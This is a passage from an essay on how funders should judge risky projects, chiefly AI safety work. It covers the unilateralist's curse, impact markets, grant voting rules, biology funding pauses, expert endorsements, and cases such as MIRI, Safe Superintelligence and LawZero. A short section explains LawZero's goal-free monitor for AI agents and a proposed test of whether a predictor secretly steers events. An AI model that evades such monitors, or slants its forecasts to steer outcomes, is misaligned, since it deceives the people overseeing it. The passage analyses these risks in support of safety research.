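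A funder who can't reach the others can still allow for them by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value than it would if it were deciding alone. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate how much higher, assuming that projects' true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in funders' estimates. With two funders, each should pay only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold is 1. If four funders follow this rule, the chance that at least one backs the project worth −1 is about 9%, compared with 50% if they ignore one another. The chance that at least one backs a project worth +1 is still about 94%. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can make these calculations in practice. A funder who merely remembers that others have also looked at the project will at least adjust in the right direction.

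### Paying for success and not for damage

The model assumes that every funder cares about harm to others as much as about benefits. Funders who bear none of the harm will back too many gambles even if their estimates are perfect. The clearest example is a proposal for charity called an impact market.

*Impact Markets* (2022) describes how an impact market would work. Someone who needs $1 million for a plan to end malaria in Senegal sells shares in the project to investors who hope for a profit. If the plan works, a foundation buys the shares for more than the investors paid. The foundation pays only for results, and the investors have to guess which projects will succeed.

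*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) attributes the flaw to the fact that a share can't be worth less than nothing. Shares in a project that caused a disaster are worth the same as shares in one that did nothing. In an example from the discussion of the post, a project is harmful on balance but has a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its shares would be worth $1 million. The shares are therefore worth $100,000 now, even if everybody agrees that nobody should start the project. A sceptic can't profit by betting against them, because $100,000 is the correct price.

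In ordinary giving, a harmful project can get funded if just one funder misjudges it. An impact market increases this risk because investors can also profit from a dangerous project that happens to turn out well. One proposed safeguard is for foundations to pay no more than the project was worth on the evidence available when it began. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this would hold. The price of a share depends on the future buyer willing to pay most, so one careless foundation can drive it up even if the rest are cautious, and people who know that a gamble succeeded tend to think it was a good bet all along.

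Impact Markets, a small team building such a market, answered that these dangers were real but manageable. It argued that a foundation expecting one grant in ten to succeed could cut its work to a tenth by paying only for projects that succeeded, and that prize contests already reward success this way. The team nonetheless cancelled a contest planned for the following month and set up a group to work on the risks.

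Commenters proposed requiring participants to put down a deposit, which they would lose if the project did harm, or to buy insurance that would pay for the damage. One gave the example of a man whose project is equally likely to save one life or kill two people. He would have to buy the insurance before he began, at a price that reflected one expected death. This could work for harms of ordinary size, but no deposit would come close to covering the damage from a global catastrophe, and the worst catastrophes would leave nobody alive to receive the money.

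Shares in an AI company also can't fall below zero, so their price contains almost no information about whether failure would mean a catastrophe or an ordinary bankruptcy.

### Votes, vetoes and public objections

Where funders can talk to each other, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that they accept a group decision even when they privately disagree with it. Almost any rule that takes the choice away from the most optimistic member removes the bias. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest member decide would remove it, but majority voting is more acceptable and more accurate.

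A veto lets any one member block a project. The paper treats this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member now decides. The next table compares the bad project with one worth +1, for ten funders whose errors are independent.

| Approvals needed out of ten | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 49% | almost 100% |
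| 3 | 20% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 99% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 80% |
| 10 (each has a veto) | almost 0% | 18% |

Giving every funder a veto stops 82% of the good projects. Much weaker rules remove most of the danger. Requiring just three supporters cuts the bad project's chance of being funded from 82% to 20% and barely lowers the good project's chance.

Giving every funder a veto can be too strict even when failure would be terrible. Suppose that good and bad projects are equally common, each funder mistakes one for the other 16% of the time, and a bad project does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good. The best rule based on counting approvals is then to require seven out of ten, only one more than a bare majority. A veto would give up most of the benefit to avoid a risk that is already tiny under the seven-vote rule. A stricter rule makes sense if funders tend to make the same mistakes,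 or if a bad project would end everything.

Two charitable funds that pay for work on AI risk instead give more weight to enthusiastic evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations whose managers make mostly small grants, described its method in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) as a mixture of independent voting and discussion aimed at consensus. Since then, it has generally made a grant if at least one manager is excited about it. Another manager can veto the grant, but the bar for doing so is high. In biology and policy, where a clumsy project can hurt other people's work, the managers may ask one or two outside experts, and they usually reject the application if the answer is negative.

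Funders have a reason to give only one or two experts a veto. If five experts each had a veto and each independently rejected a good project 16% of the time, only 42% of good projects would get past all five.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Its evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate numerically how useful more money would be to each applicant, then discuss and revise their estimates. Software then simulates how each recommender would spend a share of the budget. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, rather than projects that all of them are excited to fund.

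A recommender who thinks a project is harmful can argue against it and have the public list show that somebody objected, but neither prevents the Survival and Flourishing Fund from recommending money for it. In 2025 the fund recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although two or more recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that in 2024 it recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute despite several such objections, and that the full amount came from one panel of three people. The list doesn't show whether objectors expected harm or thought the project was a poor use of money.

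Objectors at first had slightly more power in a 2021 round that gave away $9.6 million, because the rules let a single recommender keep a grant off the public list, though not prevent it. The recommenders unanimously gave up this right, partly because anyone who held it and didn't use it would have seemed to approve of every grant. The software in that round also treated a project that a recommender thought dangerous almost the same as one they thought worthless. Both got nothing from that recommender, and neither opinion reduced what others could give, so a dangerous project counted as zero rather than negative, as it would in an impact market.

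The fund now also simulates an extra recommender whose figures are the average of everyone's. This recommender only adds grants of its own, which came to $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, so it can't reduce what an enthusiast has given. Tallinn can, because he decides how much weight each recommender gets and can change the final amounts.

For most of what these two funds support, such as research groups and courses, this is a sensible way to find good ideas that a committee would reject, but it is poorly suited to projects that could do great harm. Either fund could keep its present rule but require majority approval when two evaluators say that a project would probably do net harm, not merely that it is weak.

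### Mavericks who were right

The strongest evidence against all such rules is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Many scientists and reformers also acted against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear their principle would have made things better in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession.

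Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the rest. They add that societies used to discourage independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. It is less needed today because scientists win prizes for being first.

The record of past mavericks also deserves less weight when a project could kill everyone. People could survive and correct those mavericks' errors, even Austin's rabbits, so they could tolerate many failures for each success. An experiment that killed everyone would have left no historians to record it. The argument from history supports leaving ordinary research alone, but it has little bearing on a gamble that nobody could try again if it failed.

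Funders more often raise the practical objection that somebody else will pay if they refuse. The model partly supports this, because one funder's restraint helps only a little. If a funder wrongly likes the project worth −1 but declines to fund it, the project is prevented only when none of the other nine likes it, which happens 21% of the time.

But funders who assume that others will pay anyway can make that assumption true. If each of ten funders reasons this way, all ten may contribute to a project that every one of them thinks harmful. Few large projects depend on a single funder. A project that needs three backers and finds two has to shrink or wait, so a refusal can matter even when others say yes. The objection is best taken as a reason for funders to agree on a rule before an attractive applicant appears.

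### How funders of biology held back

Biologists and the governments that fund them have done this several times. In October 2014, after a series of safety failures at American government laboratories, the White House announced that federal agencies would stop new funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which are experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous or contagious. The pause covered work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It stopped 21 projects, though officials later made exceptions for ten of them.

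The government used the time to commission a risk-benefit assessment of about a thousand pages from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, while an official advisory board worked on recommendations. The consultants could mostly estimate only how much riskier one kind of experiment was than another, because there was too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate how likely a disaster was. After three years, funders still lacked that second estimate, the one they most wanted. But they had learned that only a small part of the research raised serious concern, which was enough to write a narrower rule.

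The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began requiring a special review of the most worrying proposals before funding them. The review committee saw only three projects in its first few years, partly because it relied on the funding agencies to refer cases. An agency that likes a proposal should not decide whether others get a chance to object to it.

In May 2025 President Trump replaced this approach by executive order. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects that summer. The White House science office then missed its September deadline for the new policy, so researchers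 still had no settled definition of what the prohibition covered.

A second case involved a single enthusiastic agency, the US Agency for International Development (USAID). In 2021 it launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to look for unknown viruses in wild animals. Supporters hoped to prevent pandemics by finding the viruses first. Critics feared that the collecting could infect someone, and that publishing a list of the most threatening viruses would help anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon. Officials elsewhere in the government shared these doubts, but USAID controlled the money and didn't need their consent. It closed the programme in 2023, after critics had pressed their case for almost two years. The US government was also paying the experts who thought the programme dangerous, but it had no procedure that required USAID to address their objections before work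 began.

Funders have had the best opportunity to act early with mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make such organisms themselves, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders make clear they would not support such work.

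Scientists, funders and officials discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Most participants accepted that nobody should build a mirror organism, but they disagreed about how much of the research leading towards one should stop, since some of it could produce useful medicines. No general ban exists, so the restraint still depends on funders choosing to hold back. They have given up little so far, because a mirror organism was at least a decade away and nobody was selling one.

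### Why this is harder in AI

All three cases involved research that depended on a few public agencies and foundations, so the US government could stop most of the American work at once with an announcement. Private investors supply most of the money for frontier AI, including nearly all of what Anthropic has raised, and they far outnumber the funders in those cases. With a hundred possible backers, a project worth −2 would be funded 90% of the time, even though each backer would support it only about 2% of the time.

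The cost of frontier AI provides a partial check. Few investors can pay billions of dollars alone, so a developer usually has to convince several, which works a little like requiring a second or third approval. But investors judge whether the company will make money, and they could all approve a project that each of them privately considers bad for the world. They also watch each other and treat a famous investor's participation as a reason to join, so their errors are far from independent.

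Investors, unlike foundations, also have a financial reason to fund a company that others have refused. A venture capitalist earns most from companies that others underrated, and will readily take nine refusals as a sign that the price is low. If investors agreed to deny a company money, they might have to defend the agreement under competition law.

The line would also be difficult to draw for AI. Mirror bacteria are a distinct category that nobody needs, so funders can refuse to support them without giving up much else. But the AI system that might become dangerous is an improved version of one that customers already pay for. A developer with large sales can also fund the next system from its own revenue, which leaves outside funders with no decision to make.

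Charitable funders could still bind themselves to such rules, but they control too little of the money to have much effect on an established developer. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI recommendations that year at about $29 million. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes, more than 200 times as much. An agreement among donors would most affect a new organisation that has not yet found investors, such as DeepMind in 2010.

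Letting everyone who funds AI vote would not be enough either. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have been among them but stayed away because they thought the project was a bad idea. Investors who refuse on principle to fund AI developers would have no say, and neither would the public. Governments can represent both groups, but they don't supply most of the money, so they can't restrain AI developers just by attaching rules to grants. The 2025 order on biology had the same limit. For research without federal funding, it could only tell officials to draw up a strategy and, if they lacked the power to act, to propose new laws.

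## Judging work the funder cannot check

In 2023 a donor wrote on a web forum that they would have given the Long-Term Future Fund $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they hadn't come across the theory that AI safety is really a way of raising money to make AI more powerful. The theory seemed at least partly true to the donor, who saw no practical way to find out how true it was and so didn't give the money.

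One of the fund's managers answered that nobody could honestly promise that a gift would do good. The manager doubted that any attempt to improve humanity's long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of leaving the world better off. The manager also gave reasons to distrust the fund itself: some people it had supported went on to work for frontier developers, and it had kept poor records of which past grants did harm. A colleague worried less about people advancing AI capabilities by accident, because nearly all the capability advances from the safety movement had come from people who set out to make AI more capable. The colleague also suspected that a shortage of grants was pushing safety researchers into jobs at Anthropic.

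A 60% chance of doing good is less discouraging for a hundred grants than for one. If the grants are independent, there is about a 97% chance that more than half will do good. But the manager pointed out that grants based on the same assumptions about the world tend to go wrong together, and that one terrible grant could cancel out all the good ones. This answer was franker than most funders give, but the donor still could not tell whether to send the money.

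### Why the donor can't simply check

Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973 and used repairs as one of their examples. If a garage replaces a part and the car then runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part needed replacing.

A funder of AI safety work learns little about the quality of that work from the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose one method leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe and another leaves 20%, and the funder starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it paid for the better one. If the system then runs without a catastrophe, that chance rises only to 53%. The funder would learn more from a catastrophe, but too late to use the information.

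The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) why people often prefer to buy services they can't check from a nonprofit. In one of his examples, a donor pays an organisation to feed hungry people abroad but never meets them and can't tell whether the food arrived. A company could deliver less than it promised and pay its shareholders the difference. A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but the law forbids it to distribute that surplus to the people who control the organisation. They therefore have less to gain from cheating, and donors accept this rule as a substitute for inspecting the work.

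Hansmann knew that the protection was incomplete, since managers can still overpay themselves or run the organisation badly. It also does nothing to prevent honest mistakes such as UNICEF's tube wells, from which UNICEF made no profit. Staff who sincerely believe in a mistaken theory of alignment will spend every dollar on it. If their project is dangerous, that could be worse than fraud, because stolen money would not go into building it.

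Other researchers can verify some safety research by rerunning an experiment, checking a proof or testing a program, but they can't tell whether the result will still hold for a system far more capable than any that exists. A funder can ask applicants which of their claims an outsider could test now, and then look at how much of the case for the project depends on the rest.

### What a layperson can go on

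In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments the experts give, the number of other experts who agree with them, their credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their record of being right.

A layperson who can't follow a technical argument can still notice whether one side answers the other's objections. Goldman considered such answers some indirect evidence of expertise. But the Singularity Institute did badly on this test in 2012, and Bostrom later did well with much the same argument, so the test partly measures skill at writing. A funder can reduce that effect by paying a capable critic to write the best objections and asking the applicant to answer each one.

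Researchers in this field have impressive credentials, but these don't help a funder much in judging whether a project will reduce the danger. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 image recognition paper that set off the deep learning boom, and later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on the same methods. Both have shown that they can make machines learn, but nobody has yet kept a superintelligence under control, and the two men have chosen very different ways to try.

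A layperson can examine experts' interests more easily than their work. A researcher who owns shares in an AI developer gains if funders believe its plan is safe. A charity's staff need the next grant, and a famous scientist has a reputation to protect. Goldman also worried about biases that a whole field shares. People who think a plan is hopeless rarely take jobs carrying it out, so those who know the plan best are mostly people who liked it from the start.

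Track records may be the best of the five. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can look at the sky on the day. Funders can arrange similar tests by asking applicants to predict, with dates, what their next experiments will find, and to say which results would make them give up. Karnofsky's 2012 organisational tests worked similarly, since anyone could see that the institute had lost money to theft. But a good record on small predictions is only modest evidence about the final danger, because a method that works on every weak system can still fail on the first strong one.

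### How much an endorsement is worth

Goldman's remaining kind of evidence, agreement among experts, is the easiest to overrate. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if a thousand followers agree, they add no evidence beyond the guru's own word, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an approval should count. Suppose a funder starts with a 30% belief that a plan is sound. A friendly endorser approves 80% of sound plans but also 60% of unsound ones. If this endorser approves, the chance that the plan is sound becomes

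(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 = 36%

Suppose 30% of plans are sound, and an independent reviewer approves 80% of sound plans but only 20% of unsound ones. The reviewer's approval raises the chance that a plan is sound from 30% to 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. Approval from someone who recognises sound plans equally well but approves more unsound ones would raise it less. An endorsement from a famous supporter who never turns anybody down is therefore very weak evidence that a plan is sound.

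The same formula covers several approvals:

| What the funder learns | Chance that the plan is sound |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| One friendly endorser approves | 36% |
| Three friendly endorsers approve, each judging alone | 50% |
| One independent reviewer approves | 63% |
| A second reviewer, who copies the first half the time, also approves | 72% |
| Two reviewers approve, each judging alone | 87% |

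An ally's refusal to endorse a project is more informative than an ally's approval. If an ally declines, the chance that the project is good falls from 30% to 18%, because even someone inclined to say yes has found something wrong. A funder should therefore ask the applicant's allies whether they have declined to support the project, and why.

It also matters who picks the reviewers. Suppose the applicant consults three independent reviewers and shows the funder one approval without mentioning the other two. An unsound plan has a 49% chance of getting at least one approval from three such reviewers, so the funder should raise its estimate that the plan is sound only to 47%, not 63%. If the applicant consulted six, the estimate should rise only to 37%, about the same as for a single friend. The funder can avoid this by choosing the reviewers itself or insisting on seeing every review.

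Independent reviewers are scarce in AI safety. The field is small, and many of its researchers have trained together, worked for the same few organisations and taken money from the same foundations. Academics from outside the field are more independent but may know little about the problem, so they would approve more unsound plans and reject more sound ones. A 63% chance that a plan is sound leaves more than one chance in three that it isn't. A funder might accept that risk for a research paper, but hardly for the launch of a superintelligence.

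### Borrowing the judgement of a larger funder

Small donors often rely on a large donor to have checked a charity. The economists Dean Karlan and John List tested this with TechnoServe, a charity that works to reduce poverty, in *How can Bill and Melinda Gates increase other people's donations to fund public goods?* (2020). In one experiment, TechnoServe wrote to previous donors, telling some that the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation would match their gifts and not mentioning a match to the others. Those told about the match gave more often and in larger amounts.

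That result could mean that people like having their gifts multiplied. So in a second experiment, the charity wrote to people who had never given to it. The letters offered to match their gifts and said the money would come from either the Gates Foundation or an unnamed donor. Both groups received the same offer, so only the name could explain a difference. Naming the foundation brought in more and larger gifts. The effect continued after the matching period ended, and was much larger among people who had given to charities that fight poverty.

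Karlan and List interpret the funder's name as a signal of quality. The effect persisted after the match ended and gifts were no longer being multiplied, which supports their interpretation. Their experiments show that donors follow a respected funder, but didn't test whether donors are right to do so. Following a foundation makes sense if it has examined the charity closely. But if it gave for some other reason, such as curiosity or a wish to support a young field, the donors who follow it are wrongly assuming that it assessed the charity. Another funder may then count the foundation and these donors as independent supporters.

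Open Philanthropy had this danger in mind when it first considered a grant to MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. In 2016 it asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review several of MIRI's recent papers. MIRI was then working on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should think and choose. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the work was unlikely to reduce the danger much compared with other research it could fund. It described the output as roughly what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

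Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its account of the next grant, explains that it valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, unusual perspective and history of work on the problem. It kept the earlier grant small because it doubted the research approach, found the technical quality hard to judge, and feared that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

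A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half of its annual budget. The main reason was one very positive review of a single piece of MIRI's work, on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The method treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader using a practical strategy could make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less about what a large one would signal.

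Most of the opinions and arguments from Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were still unfavourable. As the arithmetic for hidden reviews shows, finding one enthusiast after a long search is weak evidence that a plan is probably sound. But Open Philanthropy claimed only that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and one excellent, excited reviewer is considerable evidence for that. The same reasoning would be dangerous for a project that could do great harm, because the funder would also need to know about the possible bad outcomes.

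MIRI's work became harder to check in November 2018, when it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly for fear of speeding up AI. Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, and relied on a committee of people from the effective altruism movement to help set the amounts. At the end of 2020 MIRI said that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Outsiders could not have established this themselves, so the funders depended on MIRI's leaders to admit it.

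### Grantmakers who rarely find out whether they were right

Experience with hundreds of projects might help a grantmaker judge one that is hard to check. In 2025 the head of an American group that lobbied for AI regulation argued that professional grantmakers in AI safety lack this experience. He looked up the careers of the people who made AI safety grants at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation, though a few had done other jobs, such as fundraising, at ordinary charities. He sent the funders a draft to check, and said their corrections did not change his main point.

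He compared this with his earlier work on grants for homelessness services, where independent judges scored each application against a written list of criteria. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Applicants knew the criteria beforehand and could see everybody's score afterwards, but he had never learned what AI funders expected his own group to achieve with about $2 million.

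The critic had a personal stake, since his group depended on such funders, but his complaint about secrecy still seems fair. With a written list of criteria, grantmakers would have to say how much weight they give to, for instance, the chance that a project speeds up AI, which is what the donor with $300,000 wanted to know. But reductions in the risk of extinction can't be counted as easily as apartments. The critic acknowledged this, writing that the results of work on AI policy are distant and speculative, and that a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Experience at an ordinary foundation would not supply the missing feedback. Awarding points for citations or meetings with officials could also mislead funders, as UNICEF's count of wells did.

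Some people have tried to evaluate this work in public. From 2016 to 2021, a donor writing as Larks published a yearly review of AI safety research and commented on the organisations that produced it. At a 2025 conference, participants discussed how to build an equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety and spent much of the session on whether to count citations. Neither effort solved the problem of judging whether a paper makes a catastrophe less likely, but a public review lets other people find its mistakes.

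Public forecasting turns vague impressions of an organisation into questions with a date and a definite answer, which suits Goldman's eclipse test well. Forecasters have recently applied this method to one of the most secretive AI developers.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, as quoted by Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, the company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities. The founders said that their investors and business model served that goal, and pledged that no "management overhead or product cycles" would distract them (Fortune, 2024). The argument for this plan is that a company with nothing to sell has no reason to release something before it is safe.

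Investors gave SSI $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025. Nvidia added a reported $5 billion in July 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The three rounds total $8 billion, $1 billion more than the figure Globes gave in August. The 2025 round valued SSI at $32 billion. By then Alphabet, Google's owner and a competitor of SSI, had also invested, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

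An outside funder can check very little of the work they paid for. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that SSI has published no research and that its website long held only a short mission statement and a link for job applicants. This is unusual even among young AI laboratories. Singh cites a count by *The Economist* in which slightly more than half of 29 such companies had published some code.

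SSI employs roughly 50 people. In June 2025 it reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company, after which Gross left to work for Meta and Sutskever became chief executive. Refusing what was presumably a great deal of money suggests that Sutskever means what he says about his plan, but it does not indicate whether the plan would work.

Most of what the public knows about his thinking comes from interviews. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had gone through an age of research, which lasted until 2020, and then an age of scaling, when developers mostly added data and computing power. He thought a new age of research was beginning, because today's models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. His argument is about why AI isn't more capable, and a funder who cares about safety would want to hear as much about alignment.

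Nvidia may know more about the work of Safe Superintelligence (SSI). According to the companies' announcement, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), SSI will get about ten times its previous computing power and Nvidia will draw on SSI's technical insights for its own products. But Nvidia sells the processors that AI developers need, so it would gain from a promising AI company whether or not the company's safety plan was sound. Its approval is therefore closer to a friendly endorsement than to an independent review.

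Events in August 2026 show how unreliable such endorsements can be. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI would launch its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, said he had just been given access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name the developer, but many people assumed he meant SSI. Globes reported speculation that the model could keep learning after its training ended by updating its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while reading a document.

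As of 14 November 2026, 29 months after SSI was founded, FutureSearch (2026) could find no model, product, paper or public demonstration from the company. There was therefore no safety policy to accompany a model either. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish their safety frameworks only if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year. A company with no products can stay below that limit however much it raises from investors.

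If the speculation about continual learning was right, a published policy would matter even more. Developers normally test a model and then release that same model, but one that keeps changing in use could pass every test and behave differently a month later. This is a reason to doubt the experts Globes consulted, who expected such a model to be safer. They were also not at all certain that SSI had succeeded in building a safer AI.

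In August, FutureSearch gave a 38% chance that SSI would release or announce something before the end of 2026. It cut this to 8% after the rumour came to nothing, and to 5% by mid-November. It also gave a 42% chance that SSI would show the public nothing before 2029, and expected SSI to match the leading developers around April 2031, still without publishing anything. These are one firm's estimates, and the firm is careless about some details, since its two reports date the Patel interview more than half a year apart. A funder can at least compare the forecasts with events, but they are about whether SSI will publish, and a release could as easily be bad for safety as good.

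SSI has a serious reason for its silence, since a discovery that makes superintelligence possible could be disastrous in a careless rival's hands. The Singularity Institute's staff had the same worry in 2011. But a company with a dangerous discovery and a company with no discovery would both publish nothing, so outsiders can't learn much from the silence. A funder could ask SSI to show its safety plan in confidence to reviewers the funder chooses. The funder could also ask SSI to write down its predictions, publish a digital fingerprint of the document now, and release the text later. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the text in the meantime.

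### LawZero

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Its initial backers, including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding for LawZero. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as 150 million Canadian dollars from Canada and €100 million from Germany. The money will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and a computing centre in Canada.

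LawZero wants to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. Bengio and his colleagues set out the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data and give each a probability. Another part would answer questions by combining the predictions of all the plausible theories, so the answer stays uncertain where the theories disagree.

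It would first be used as a guard for other AI systems. When an AI agent proposes an action, the guard estimates the probability that it would cause serious harm, and blocks it if that probability is above a set limit. The plan assumes that the guard's estimates are honest. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) presents a mathematical framework for that assumption. LawZero calls the framework a formal safety case, meaning an argument from stated premises to the conclusion that a system is safe.

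A funder can hire a mathematician to check whether a mathematical argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Nobody outside SSI can do this for Sutskever's plan. Checking whether the premises are true of an enormous trained network is much harder, because training only approximates the ideal system in the mathematics. Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography also applies here.

Much of the criticism of LawZero's approach predates LawZero. Scientist AI resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, so it faces Tallinn's objection that a short program can turn a tool into an agent. Tallinn now helps to fund LawZero, so he presumably thinks the approach is worth trying anyway. The system could be useful as a guard inside a company that wants to be careful, but a thief could misuse it, so security is as important for LawZero as for a developer that builds agents.

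In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen raised a different objection, arguing that agents will outperform tools even at purely intellectual work because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. If he is right, a guard without goals may fall behind the systems it monitors. Bengio told *The Guardian*, as TRT World reports, that the guard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He said he wanted to demonstrate the method on a small scale before asking donors, governments or AI companies to fund training it at the scale of the leading systems.

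LawZero's work could add to the danger mainly because it requires a predictor as capable as the best agents, which would also be valuable to the people who build agents. LawZero promises that Scientist AI will speed up scientific discovery, so greater capability is part of what it offers. A funder could ask, as with any work that risks capability spillover, whether the method improves safety more than it helps developers who want only the capability.

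The governments' support is weak evidence that the plan is sound. In the announcement by LawZero (2026), the Canadian ministers speak of sovereignty, jobs and competitive industries. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, describes a system that works purely on facts and pursues no goals of its own, but the research still has to establish that the system would do this. These are reasonable motives for a government, but they would be just as strong if the mathematics were wrong. A donor who treats the two governments as technical reviewers would be making the same mistake that donors can make when they follow the Gates Foundation's name.

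LawZero also chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", a phrase quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Hansmann's rule protects it from shareholders who want a return, but not from governments that may soon supply most of its budget and would like to see results at home.

Researchers can at least begin to test a predictor's honesty on today's systems. They could ask a trained predictor the same question twice, once when its answer will stay in a sealed file and once when people will act on it. An honest predictor may give different answers, because acting on a forecast can change the outcome, but the difference should match the actual effect of people's actions. If the answers consistently lean towards self-fulfilling forecasts, the system is steering events. LawZero could run this experiment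 on a small model before it spends most of the $300 million, and publish the result whatever it is.

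## Whether AI developers keep their safety promises

A funder who can't judge a developer's research can still check whether the developer keeps its promises. Outsiders can often see whether a company stopped when it said it would, or let in the inspectors it had invited. This doesn't show whether an alignment method works, but a developer that drops its promises when they become inconvenient is a poor choice for work the funder has to take on trust.

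### Why most promises reveal so little

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might prefer people with degrees even if the courses had taught them nothing. Able students find a degree easier to earn, so they are more likely to get one, and a degree is therefore better evidence of ability than an applicant's own assurances. A costly signal from an organisation works in the same way, because an untrustworthy organisation would find it too burdensome to imitate. A careless developer can say that safety comes first as easily as a careful one, so both will say it.

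A safety promise also costs a developer little until the developer has to keep it. Suppose a developer's reputation for safety is worth $500 million, because researchers and customers prefer careful companies, and one broken promise would destroy that reputation. The developer will keep any promise that costs less than $500 million, whether or not its leaders care about safety. Ten years of keeping promises that cost $10 million each would reveal very little about what it would do when a promise cost $5 billion.

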